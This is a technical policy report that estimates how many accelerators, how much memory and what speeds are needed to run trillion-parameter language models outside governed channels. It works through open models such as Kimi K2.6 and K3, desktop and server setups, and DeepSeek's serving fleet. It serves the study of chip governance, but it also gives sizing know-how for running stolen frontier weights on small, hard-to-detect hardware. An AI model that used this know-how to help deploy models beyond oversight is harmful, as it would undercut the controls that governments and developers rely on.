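# The hardware needed to run frontier-scale AI models outside governed channels

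## From parameter count to chip count

A trained large language model is a file of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and the largest have trillions. Anyone with the file and enough accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, can run the model without the developer's help or permission. The best-known accelerator is Nvidia's H100. From here on, "chip" always means an accelerator.

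Chip governance refers to laws and proposals for controlling AI by restricting who may buy or rent accelerators and tracking where they go. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the general case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, so a government can count and withhold them, while model weights can be copied as easily as any other file. They also noted that individual copies of a model run on fairly little hardware, which makes the computers involved extremely hard to find. Controls on chips will therefore be less effective against small deployments, especially once the weights are easy to obtain.

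"Fairly little" hardware could mean a desktop or a warehouse, and the difference matters a good deal. If someone other than the developer has the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), how much hardware would they need to run it, and would anyone notice that hardware?

A governed channel is a route to a model or to chips along which somebody can check users or refuse them, such as the developer's own hosted service, a cloud company that verifies its customers, an export under licence, or a data centre on an official register. Model weights leave these channels mainly when developers publish them or when somebody steals them, by hacking the developer or with an insider's help. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best models with published weights, known as open-weight models, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since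 January 2026.

### Room for the weights

To run at a useful speed, a model has to sit in accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to each chip. An H100 has 80 GB of it. Nvidia lists 141 GB for the H200, a later version of the same chip, and Nvidia lists 13.4 TB for the GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 newer chips that works as one machine. A model too big for one chip gets divided among several. The room it takes is a single multiplication:

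*weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

A weight stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so a trillion weights take 2 TB. Storing each weight in fewer bits, called quantization, shrinks the file in proportion, to 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Quantization rounds each weight more coarsely, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat, though a developer can limit the loss by applying the rounding during training.

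The table applies the multiplication to five model sizes (own calculation), assuming that every weight has the same number of bits and that nothing else is in memory. The results are rounded up to whole chips or racks.

| Parameters | Bits per weight | Weights (TB) | H100s (80 GB) | H200s (141 GB) | GB200 racks (13.4 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 trillion | 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
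| 0.5 trillion | 16 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2 | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 trillion | 4 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 trillion | 8 | 2 | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 trillion | 16 | 4 | 50 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 trillion | 4 | 2.5 | 32 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 trillion | 8 | 5 | 63 | 36 | 1 |
| 5 trillion | 16 | 10 | 125 | 71 | 1 |
| 10 trillion | 4 | 5 | 63 | 36 | 1 |
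| 10 trillion | 8 | 10 | 125 | 71 | 1 |
| 10 trillion | 16 | 20 | 250 | 142 | 2 |

These chip counts are minimums, and some are too low to work in practice. For example, 25 H100s hold exactly 2 TB, so the model's weights would leave no memory for the text it is processing.

The formula can be checked against Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists 1 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights, for which the formula gives 500 GB. The cloud vendor Hyperstack puts the released weights at about 595 GB, and *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, gives a memory requirement of about 640 GB. Part of the gap probably comes from the format, since most 4-bit schemes store a scaling factor with each small group of weights, and developers often leave the more sensitive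 layers at 16 bits. The 640 GB figure is also exactly what eight 80 GB chips hold, so it may describe the smallest server that works rather than a measured load. On these numbers, the 4-bit rows of the table should be some 20 to 30 percent higher.

This error affects the chip counts less than one might expect, because a server usually holds eight chips and rounding to whole servers absorbs much of it. For K2.6 the table gives seven H100s. Hyperstack calls a server of eight H100s the smallest practical configuration, and only for checking that the model starts and answers at all. The normal recommendation is eight H200s, for instance in vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, the page for a sister model, allows any equivalent set of chips with about 640 GB of memory in total.

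The deployment guides show the effect of quantization. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* gives a minimum of 16 H800s (a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market) for an earlier trillion-parameter Kimi model at 8 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives a minimum of eight H200s for a 4-bit successor, even with room for a text of 256,000 tokens (a token is a chunk of text, typically somewhat shorter than a word). Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many. At 4 bits, these take up 1.4 TB, which requires ten H200s by the formula, but vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists two H200 servers, or 16 chips.

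The chips that share a model also need fast links between them, because they must exchange intermediate results for every token they process. Thirteen H100s in separate offices would meet the chip count in the table but run the model very poorly. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* explains that a single fast network joins all 72 chips in a GB200 rack, so an operator can spread a model over dozens of them without using the slower connections between servers.

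### The sizes of closed models

The leading companies do not disclose their models' parameter counts, so it is hard to say which row applies to a closed frontier model. The best-known recent estimate illustrates how far to trust such estimates.

In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to infer the sizes of closed models from how many obscure factual questions each one answers correctly. He reasoned that a network with more weights can store more unconnected facts, so he could estimate a closed model's size from its score on a long quiz calibrated on 89 open models of known size. The method gave 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, though newer models have since overtaken it. Thompson, who keeps a running table of model sizes, reports a 90 percent interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

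Two researchers then re-ran the work in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found that Li's code set a model's score to zero on any tier of questions where its wrong answers should have pushed it below zero. This raised small models' scores and inflated the size estimates extrapolated for large ones. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they fixed both problems as far as they could, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters. They did not trust that number either, and presented it as evidence that the method's results depend heavily on its settings. Li agreed that the technique cannot yet size closed models reliably, after his own re-runs gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

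The other evidence is weaker. Elon Musk has said that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*), but he was describing his own company's unreleased model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) infers from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, but the inference depends on a guess about OpenAI's profit margin. The evidence perhaps supports no estimate more precise than one to ten trillion parameters.

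The uncertainty about GPT-5.5's size matters less for counting chips than it might. At 8 bits, a 1.5-trillion-parameter model needs at least 11 H200s and a 9.7-trillion-parameter model needs at least 69 (own calculation from the same formula). The disputed estimates therefore correspond to two or nine eight-chip servers, and either version would fit in a single GB200 rack.

### What each session adds

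Weights are a fixed cost. The variable one comes from the text in front of the model.

To produce each new token, a language model looks back over all the tokens before it, in an operation known as attention. Recomputing everything about the earlier text at every step would be hopelessly wasteful, so the serving software keeps a set of intermediate values (keys and values, in the jargon) for each token the model has already processed. This store is the KV cache. It sits in accelerator memory next to the weights, it grows with every token, and each session, meaning each separate conversation or task in progress, has its own:

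*KV-cache memory = bytes per token × tokens of context × number of sessions*

Epoch AI calculates that an 8,000-token session with Kimi K2.6 takes about 280 MB of memory, or 35 KB per token, with one byte for each stored value. At that rate, a session of 128,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI uses to represent long coding jobs, takes about 4.5 GB, and one that fills the model's 262,144-token window takes about 9 GB.

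The bytes per token depend heavily on the design of the attention mechanism. K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed summary of each token instead of the full keys and values. Discoverer puts the saving at about tenfold compared with the standard design. Without the compression, the same 128,000-token session would take up about 45 GB, more than half of an H100's memory. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore differ greatly in how many sessions fit on the same chips, and for a closed model, outsiders know neither the parameter count nor the number of sessions that fit.

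### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Fitting in memory makes a model runnable. How fast it runs depends on two further properties of the chips: how many arithmetic operations they perform each second, and how many bytes they can fetch from their memory each second, which is the memory bandwidth (4.8 TB a second on an H200). Epoch AI models the time for any step as whichever of the two jobs takes longer:

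*time per step = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)*

Taking the larger of the two times rather than their sum is a reasonable simplification. A chip can fetch the weights for the model's next layer while it computes the current one, so the quicker job mostly adds little to the total time. Often one job is so much slower that the sum is close to the larger time anyway.

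The formula gives a different bottleneck for each of the two stages of a model's work. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, processing all of its tokens in parallel and filling the KV cache. Each active weight requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and attention adds more. The chips fetch the weights once and use them on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's figures for K2.6 on a GB200 rack are about 1 millisecond of arithmetic for each 8,000-token prompt and about 0.9 milliseconds to read the weights, which happens once for the whole batch.

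The arithmetic needed to process a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length. By Epoch AI's formula, attention in K2.6 takes about a quarter as much arithmetic as the rest of the model at 8,000 tokens, and about four times as much at 128,000 (own calculation, using the 61 layers and 64 attention heads on the model card and 128 values per head).

In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chips must fetch the weights again, along with the session's whole KV cache, and they do only a little arithmetic with each byte, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

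The limit would be much harsher if the chips had to read every weight for each token. Most recent large models avoid this with a design called mixture-of-experts. Nearly every layer of K2.6 is divided into 384 blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks eight of them for each token. Only 32 billion of the trillion parameters are active for any one token, so at 4 bits a session running alone reads about 16 GB per token instead of 500 GB. All 500 GB must still be in memory, because the next token may use different experts.

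Serving many sessions at once changes the calculation again. The software groups the sessions into a batch and generates one token for each per step. The router sends tokens from different sessions to different experts, so larger batches use more of the model at each step. The figures below are this report's own calculations for K2.6 at 4 bits. They assume that the router distributes tokens evenly and independently across experts, which real routers do only approximately.

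| Sessions in the batch | Experts read per step | Weights read per step | Weights read per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| 10 | 19% | 100 GB | 10 GB |
| 100 | 88% | 440 GB | 4.4 GB |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 500 GB | 0.5 GB |

Batching the first few sessions saves little weight reading, because each session uses largely different experts. At around a hundred sessions, the batch reads almost the whole model, so each further session adds almost nothing to the weight traffic. Epoch AI puts this turning point at about the same batch size. Each session's KV cache must still be read separately. Between one session and a thousand, weight reading per session falls about thirtyfold. Weight memory per session falls even more, because the same 500 GB of weights can serve one session or a thousand.

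Real machines perform well below the formula's predictions. When Epoch AI compared its theory with published benchmark runs, the theory was too optimistic by a factor of five on average, though the gap was smaller for the runs with the highest throughput. Fitting the theory to 111 runs of K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6, gave 65 percent of the chips' rated arithmetic speed, 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend passing data to each other. The fixed delay is another overhead that is divided among the sessions in a batch but falls entirely on a session run alone.

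Operators recover some of the loss with software. In speculative decoding, for example, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass. According to Epoch AI, this multiplies overall throughput by 1.6 to 2. Such techniques increase speed but leave the memory requirement roughly unchanged.

### One loaded instance, many agents

A single server of eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory. K2.6's weights take up a theoretical 500 GB, which leaves 628 GB. Each 128,000-token session needs 4.5 GB of cache, so the server has room for about 140 of them. The table repeats the calculation for other session lengths and for the 640 GB that Discoverer gives as the size of the weights (own calculation from Epoch AI's cache figure, with no allowance for the serving software's working space).

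| Context per session | KV cache per session | Sessions, weights at 500 GB | Sessions, weights at 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 2,200 | 1,700 |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.9 GB | 720 | 560 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 140 | 110 |
| 262,144 tokens | 9.2 GB | 68 | 53 |

These numbers could be too high or too low. An operator who stores the cache at two bytes per value instead of one gets half as many sessions. But sessions working on related tasks often begin with the same long instructions, and the software can keep a single copy of that shared beginning. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, describes very high reuse of this kind in agent workloads. It also describes systems that move part of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives when accelerator memory runs short. A session waiting for a program to finish does not need its cache on the chip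 in the meantime.

A memory count doesn't show how fast the server would run. With the memory full, each decoding step must read nearly all 1,128 GB, which takes eight H200s about 29 milliseconds at their rated bandwidth. That limits each session to about 34 tokens a second. At Epoch AI's fitted efficiency, the speed would be closer to 10 (own calculation, assuming the fit applies to this server). Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users will tolerate, but an unattended agent has no user waiting to read its output, and someone running a stolen model may well accept a slower machine if it is also smaller. Measurements on real servers are a better guide to speed than this theoretical limit.

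The example does settle which unit to count. When people speak of running many "copies" of an AI system in parallel, they could mean loaded instances or agents. A loaded instance is one complete set of weights in memory, and it needs the chip counts in the first table. An agent is one session of the model working on a task, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents that run in parallel share a loaded instance, so each needs only its own KV cache and a share of the machine's time. Hardware buyers have started to count this way too. Artificial Analysis, which publishes AI benchmarks, now replays recorded coding sessions on a system and measures how many simultaneous agents it sustains at an acceptable speed.

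The minimum number of chips for a group of agents is then

*chips = (weight memory + KV-cache memory) ÷ memory per chip*

rounded up. Once the weights are in place, every additional H200 makes room for about 31 more long sessions.

Moonshot AI advertises K2.6 as able to direct 300 sub-agents through 4,000 coordinated steps in one run. If each sub-agent needed its own server of eight H200s, the run would take 2,400 chips and a facility with enough power for them. If the sub-agents shared one instance and each had a full 128,000 tokens, the formula gives 14 H200s, which would fit in two servers. With 25,000 tokens each, which Epoch AI takes as typical of an agent's coding request, all 300 would fit on one server (own calculation, for memory alone).

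Sastry and colleagues' point that AI hardware is detectable applies to large sites, which often have thousands of chips and use a lot of electricity. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so the sixteen chips in two eight-chip servers draw only about 11 kilowatts at full load, not counting fans and ordinary processors.

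## One trillion-parameter open model on a single machine

Open-weight models are the easiest case to work out because their developers publish the model sizes, which closed companies keep secret, and nobody has to steal the weights. A trillion-parameter model can run on a desktop computer with an unusually large memory, a server that has a graphics card but keeps most of the model in ordinary memory, or a server with eight accelerators, though at very different speeds.

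### The largest open models

The table covers six of the largest open-weight models of 2026. The weight sizes are this report's calculations. They include the scaling factors that 4-bit formats need and assume 16 bits per weight for the non-expert layers of K2.6 and K3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Released precision | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4-bit | 1.6 TB |
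| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 4-bit experts, mostly 8-bit elsewhere | 0.9 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | not stated | 1.05 TB if 8-bit |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | mostly 8-bit | 1.0 TB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4-bit | 0.6 TB |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.75 trillion | 40 billion | 8-bit | 0.75 TB |

The Kimi figures come from Moonshot AI's model cards for K2.6 and K3. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, gives the parameter counts for V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives its numerical precision. In August, DeepSeek replaced that version with a slightly larger one, which has 1.65 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA (2026). The Mistral row uses figures from the French company Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The MiMo figures come from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and are for V2.5-Pro, the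 predecessor of its current V2.6-Pro.

The Chinese company Z.ai developed GLM-5.3. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* counts 753 billion parameters in the file, while Z.ai lists 744 billion for the model family, with 40 billion active. Z.ai's repository, *GLM-5.3* (2026), stores the weights at 8 bits.

Five of the six models fit in the 1,128 GB of memory on a server with eight H200s, although MiMo-V2.5-Pro would leave only about 100 GB for the text it is processing. Such a server counts as eight H100-equivalents, half the registration threshold in the draft treaty discussed later. K3 doesn't fit. Dell lists K2.6 as compatible with its H200 servers but lists K3 only for a newer server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of these chips hold about 2.3 TB, enough to run K3 on a single machine. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis, but that advice is for serving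 many customers efficiently, and a single user can ignore it.

### How many bytes a token takes

A session running alone can go no faster than the machine can read the weights for each token:

*highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights*

K3's active parameters are easy to underestimate because every token passes through layers that are not divided into selectable experts, such as the attention layers and two shared experts that are always on. Moonshot AI's figure of 104 billion active parameters includes these layers. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) estimated 50 billion when Moonshot AI announced the model in July, before it released the weights. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion parameters is exactly 50 billion.

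These always-on layers affect speed even more than they affect the parameter count, because Moonshot AI left them out of the 4-bit rounding. Based on the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, K3's sixteen chosen experts have about 49 billion parameters across all layers and take up about 26 GB. The always-on layers have the other 55 billion, which take up about 111 GB at 16 bits each. The machine must therefore read about 137 GB for each token, compared with 52 GB if all these parameters were stored at 4 bits (own calculation, assuming that "excluded from quantization" means 16 bits).

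K2.6 seems to follow the same plan. If its experts use 4 bits per weight, plus a 16-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, and everything else stays at 16 bits, the file comes to about 595 GB, the size Hyperstack reports. Under the same assumptions, each token requires reading about 34 GB, with 12 GB for the chosen experts and 22 GB for the layers that are always on. The earlier figure of 16 GB, which assumed 4 bits for every weight, was too low by about half.

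### Three machines

The next table applies this to K2.6 (own calculation). The desktop matches Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip and the largest memory option at its 2025 launch, with 512 GB of memory shared between processor and graphics and a bandwidth of 819 GB a second. One such desktop can't hold the model's 595 GB, so the calculation uses two, each with half of the layers. It assumes that the ordinary server reads its main memory at 500 GB a second, roughly what twelve channels of current server memory provide, and has one 32 GB graphics card that reads at 1.8 TB a second.

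| Machine | Memory | Time to read one token's weights | Highest speed, one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked desktops | 1,024 GB | 41 ms | 24 tokens a second |
| Ordinary server with one graphics card | 1,024 GB + 32 GB | 36 ms | 28 tokens a second |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 0.9 ms | 1,100 tokens a second |

The second desktop adds memory but doesn't speed up a single session, because each token has to pass through the first machine's layers before the second machine can start on its own layers.

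The ordinary server does surprisingly well because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design. The 22 GB of always-on layers fit on the graphics card, and the experts, about 570 GB, stay in ordinary memory. That slower memory then has to supply only 12 GB per token. The card also has room for the cache of one or two 128,000-token sessions. This is an established way to run large models. KTransformers, which splits models between ordinary processors and graphics cards, is one of the three serving programs that Moonshot AI recommends for K2.6. For K3, the company instead recommends three programs for conventional accelerator servers. K3's always-on layers alone would fill four 32 GB cards.

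Real speeds are lower than these ceilings, and the eight-accelerator server loses the most. At 30 percent of rated bandwidth, the share Epoch AI fitted, eight H200s would read the weights in about 3 milliseconds. Each step also includes the fixed 5-millisecond delay for coordination between chips, which more bandwidth would not shorten. Together these limit the speed to about 125 tokens a second, a ninth of the ceiling (own calculation, assuming that the fit carries over to this server and to a single session).

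A desktop, by contrast, reads the model's weights so slowly that a 5-millisecond delay would add only an eighth to the time per token. Epoch AI fitted its model to data-centre hardware, so the 30 percent figure may not apply to a desktop. If it did, K2.6 would run at about 7 tokens a second. A range of 7 to 24 tokens a second seems a fair estimate, and the calculations below use 10.

K3 is harder to run. Four desktops could hold it but would generate at most 6 tokens a second. At launch, Moonshot AI's hosted service delivered K3 at 62 tokens a second, according to DeepLearning.AI.

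### What a slow machine is good for

At 10 tokens a second, a machine generates about 864,000 tokens a day. GLM-5.3 at its highest effort setting uses about 75,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's private set of coding tasks, according to figures collected by SemiAnalysis. Each task would take the machine about two hours, so it could attempt eleven or twelve a day. In its reasoning tests, Moonshot AI allowed K2.6 up to 98,304 tokens for a single answer. An answer that long would take nearly three hours at 10 tokens a second, and 13 minutes on the eight H200s if they were running nothing else.

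The slow machine might be enough for someone who wants one difficult question answered or one program examined overnight, because it produces the same output as the fast one, only later. It fails when there is a deadline or when the task calls for many agents.

Z.ai's results on ExploitGym, a benchmark that counts how many software-exploitation tasks a model completes, give some idea of how much a time limit reduces performance. GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks with a six-hour budget for each and 105 with two hours. The benchmark adjusts these budgets for each model's speed, so they effectively limit how much it can write. On this benchmark at least, cutting the budget by two-thirds reduced the number of completed tasks by about a fifth, a noticeable but fairly mild drop.

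Running several agents at once is a bigger problem. With ten sessions in a batch, K2.6 reads about 130 GB at every step, made up of the always-on layers and about 19 percent of its experts. The desktop's ceiling would drop from 24 tokens a second for one session to about 6 for each of ten, though total output would rise to about 63 (own calculation, with one desktop reading at a time). The eight-H200 server with its memory full runs about 140 long sessions at once, each at roughly 10 tokens a second.

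A desktop performs worst on long prompts, where arithmetic speed is the bottleneck. The eight H200s have about 47 times the desktop's bandwidth but about 260 times its arithmetic speed, if the desktop performs 30 trillion operations a second. The table shows how long K2.6 would take to write its first word (own calculation, with the desktop at its full assumed speed and the H200s at 65 percent of theirs, the figure Epoch AI fitted).

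| Prompt | Desktop | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 21 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 128,000 tokens | 23 minutes | 8 seconds |

Because of the KV cache, this delay occurs only once per text, but an agent keeps adding new text as it opens files and reads the output of its tools. With 25,000 tokens already in the session, every further 2,000 tokens would hold up the desktop for about 11 seconds. The ordinary server is held up by copying instead. Its graphics card does arithmetic quickly, but only on experts that have been copied from main memory, and copying them all takes about 9 seconds at 64 GB a second, the speed of a current graphics-card slot. This hardly matters for a long prompt, but for a short one the server may be faster if its ordinary processors handle the experts.

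Saving money is no reason to own a slow machine, because hosted services charge little for the same amount of text. Mistral AI charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4, so a day's output at 10 tokens a second would cost less than $2. At K3's price of $15 per million, it would cost about $13. People who buy the hardware anyway presumably want something that a hosted service doesn't offer. Often this will be privacy or the pleasure of tinkering, but they could also want to use a model without anyone being able to refuse them.

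### What 4 bits costs in quality

Several of the largest open models have no higher-precision release to compare with the 4-bit one. K2.6, K3 and V4 Pro all ship with their experts at 4 bits, so their published scores presumably include any accuracy lost to rounding. Moonshot AI applied the rounding to K3 during training, starting with supervised fine-tuning (the stage after initial training, in which a model learns from worked examples). A private user of K3 therefore runs the same weights as everybody else. *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) is Nvidia's repackaging of K2.6 in its own 4-bit format, for companies that serve models on its chips. Four bits is now a normal format in data centres too, rather than a compromise for people with too little memory.

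Z.ai released GLM-5.3 at 8 and 16 bits and left any further rounding to others. The cloud company Phala made a 4-bit version, described in *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8*. It started from the 16-bit weights, because rounding the 8-bit ones again would have added more error, and it used records of real coding sessions to decide how to round. The result should lose the least accuracy on coding and could lose more on other work. Phala reports about twice as much room for the KV cache as with the 8-bit weights, at the same throughput. The memory claim is consistent with the weights' sizes, since on eight H200s the 8-bit weights leave about 375 GB free and a 4-bit version leaves roughly 725 GB (own calculation, with only the experts rounded). The 4-bit version therefore lets an operator run more simultaneous sessions on the same server, but doesn't increase speed.

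Fitting K2.6 into a single 512 GB desktop, with about 40 GB left for the cache and the operating system, would require compressing its experts to about 3.5 bits per weight, including scaling factors (own calculation). Moonshot AI didn't train the model to run below 4 bits, and its published scores would no longer apply to the compressed version. Adding a second desktop avoids the problem and is probably the better choice for anyone who wants the model at full strength.

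### How capable the weights are

Epoch AI measured an average gap of about four months between open and closed models across many abilities, but the gap varies by task in the developers' own tables. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 88.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete jobs through a command line. Two of the strongest closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.0 and 88.8. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4 against their 28.6 and 32.3. Similarly, in Moonshot AI's earlier comparison, K2.6 was slightly ahead of its closed rivals on a hard programming test and behind them on expert-written questions.

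Developers choose which tests to publish and which software to run their model in, so such tables probably favor the developer's own model. K3's card discloses that the closed models did not attempt every task in Moonshot AI's in-house programming benchmark, which includes some tasks about cybersecurity and safety. Of the 80 tasks, Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a fallback model, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. These refusals lowered the closed models' scores, so the comparison understates their ability. But someone with a harmful task can use only the ability that the service allows, so an open model that is four months behind on paper may already be more useful to them.

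Cyber ability has risen particularly fast, with no increase in hardware. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributes every gain to post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished base model behaves. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai measured a rise from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. On ExploitGym with the two-hour budget, completed tasks rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai also says the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects during work with Chinese security teams.

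These are a developer's claims about its own product, but Phala Cloud compared the two models' files and confirmed that their architectures are identical. A machine set up for GLM-5.2 can therefore run GLM-5.3 with the same settings. Its owner got a much better attacker by downloading the new model, a change that could not be detected under a rule that counts chips.

A model's size is a poor guide to its ability. In August, Artificial Analysis rated GLM-5.3 level with K3 on its general index. GLM-5.3 has about a quarter of K3's parameters, and its 8-bit weights fit on an eight-H200 server that could not hold K3.

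### Small models and compute-based rules

If models keep getting better at a fixed size, some harmful uses may soon need no special machine. In January 2026 Prateek Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, argued that this had already happened. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of K2.6. Puri points out that rules based on computing power don't cover these models at all. The models fall below the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations, and they run on hardware that US export controls don't cover.

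Puri's first piece of evidence is that smaller models are reaching scores that once required larger ones. He averaged six benchmark scores for each of over 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard, and found that the model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. If that pace held for today's largest models, a 30-billion-parameter model would have the abilities of a trillion-parameter one after about 18 months (own calculation).

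There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold. Puri's measure is the 25th percentile of size among all models that reach a given score, so it falls whenever people upload more small models that reach that score, even if none is better than before. He also acknowledges that developers may tune models to the benchmarks. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52 percent, and his references suggest that the data stop around the spring of 2025. A trend among models of that period on fairly easy tests is weak evidence about long agentic tasks in 2026. Meanwhile, the largest open models have been growing. Moonshot AI went from 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion within a few months. The size needed for a fixed level of ability can still fall while the best available model gets bigger.

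Puri's second piece of evidence simulates the computing load of past campaigns of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. He broke each campaign into the texts, recordings and pictures that an AI model would have to produce, and measured the load of each item on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. He then varied the uncertain quantities, such as the length of a post, over many simulated runs. A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra chip could handle most of the resulting range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which he says cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay, would be enough for even the upper estimates.

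The finding is convincing for campaigns of this kind, and it hardly depends on small models. One of his cases is a network of automated accounts that posted some 50,000 to 100,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. At 50 tokens per message, 100,000 messages come to 5 million tokens. K2.6 would write them in about six days on the pair of desktops, at 10 tokens a second (own calculation), so the amount of text was not the obstacle.

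Puri's simulation compares the chips only by arithmetic speed and bandwidth, so it leaves out memory capacity. At the 16-bit precision he used, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB, nearly twice the memory of the largest V100. Quantization or a second chip easily solves this at 30 billion parameters, but at a trillion, memory is the main obstacle to running a model on ordinary consumer hardware.

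It matters more whether models of this size can do the harmful work well enough, and Puri himself says this is "not totally proven". The evidence is strongest for media. He cites experiments in which people recognised faked faces and voices made by small models only about 60 percent of the time, and one in which a 7-billion-parameter model was about as persuasive on politics as many larger ones. For targeted phishing emails, he has to rely on a study of Claude 3.5, a closed model. He argues that open models of around 30 billion parameters have since overtaken it on a public ranking, but that ranking reflects which chatbot answers people prefer, which is weak evidence of how well a model deceives. He does not test models on anything like the multi-step exploitation tasks on which Z.ai reports its gains.

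Puri's strongest argument is probably that thresholds low enough to catch harmful campaigns run on small models would block legitimate work first. He measured five ordinary workloads in the same way as the campaigns, including protein-structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls, and each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. One academic experiment used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. He concedes that limits on computing power still help where harm grows with scale, as with mass surveillance or drone swarms.

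## DeepSeek's serving fleet and the rack-scale systems that followed

One server with eight accelerators can run a trillion-parameter model, but companies that sell access to such models often spread each one over dozens or hundreds of chips because each chip then produces more text. In early 2025, DeepSeek gave an unusually detailed account of how it was serving its V3 and R1 models. The hardware has since aged, but unlike benchmarks, the account describes a service with real customers.

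V3 and R1 share a design with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 671 GB. A server with eight H800s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so DeepSeek needed at least two servers to load each copy of the model.

### One day in February 2025

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. The two models ran on an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s. Users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which DeepSeek had already processed 342 billion (56.3 percent) in earlier requests and could load the saved KV cache from disk. The models generated 168 billion tokens, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second.

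The rest follows by arithmetic (own calculation, taking 21 tokens a second as the typical speed).

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, on average | 226.75 servers × 8 | 1,814 |
| Chips, at peak | 278 servers × 8 | 2,224 |
| Output of the fleet | 168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds | 1.94 million tokens a second |
| Output per chip | 1.94 million ÷ 1,814 | 1,070 tokens a second |
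| Simultaneous sessions | 1.94 million ÷ 21 | 93,000 |
| Sessions per chip | 93,000 ÷ 1,814 | 51 |

The 93,000 sessions are those receiving text at a given moment, averaged over day and night. This excludes people reading an answer or typing the next question, so the service must have had far more users.

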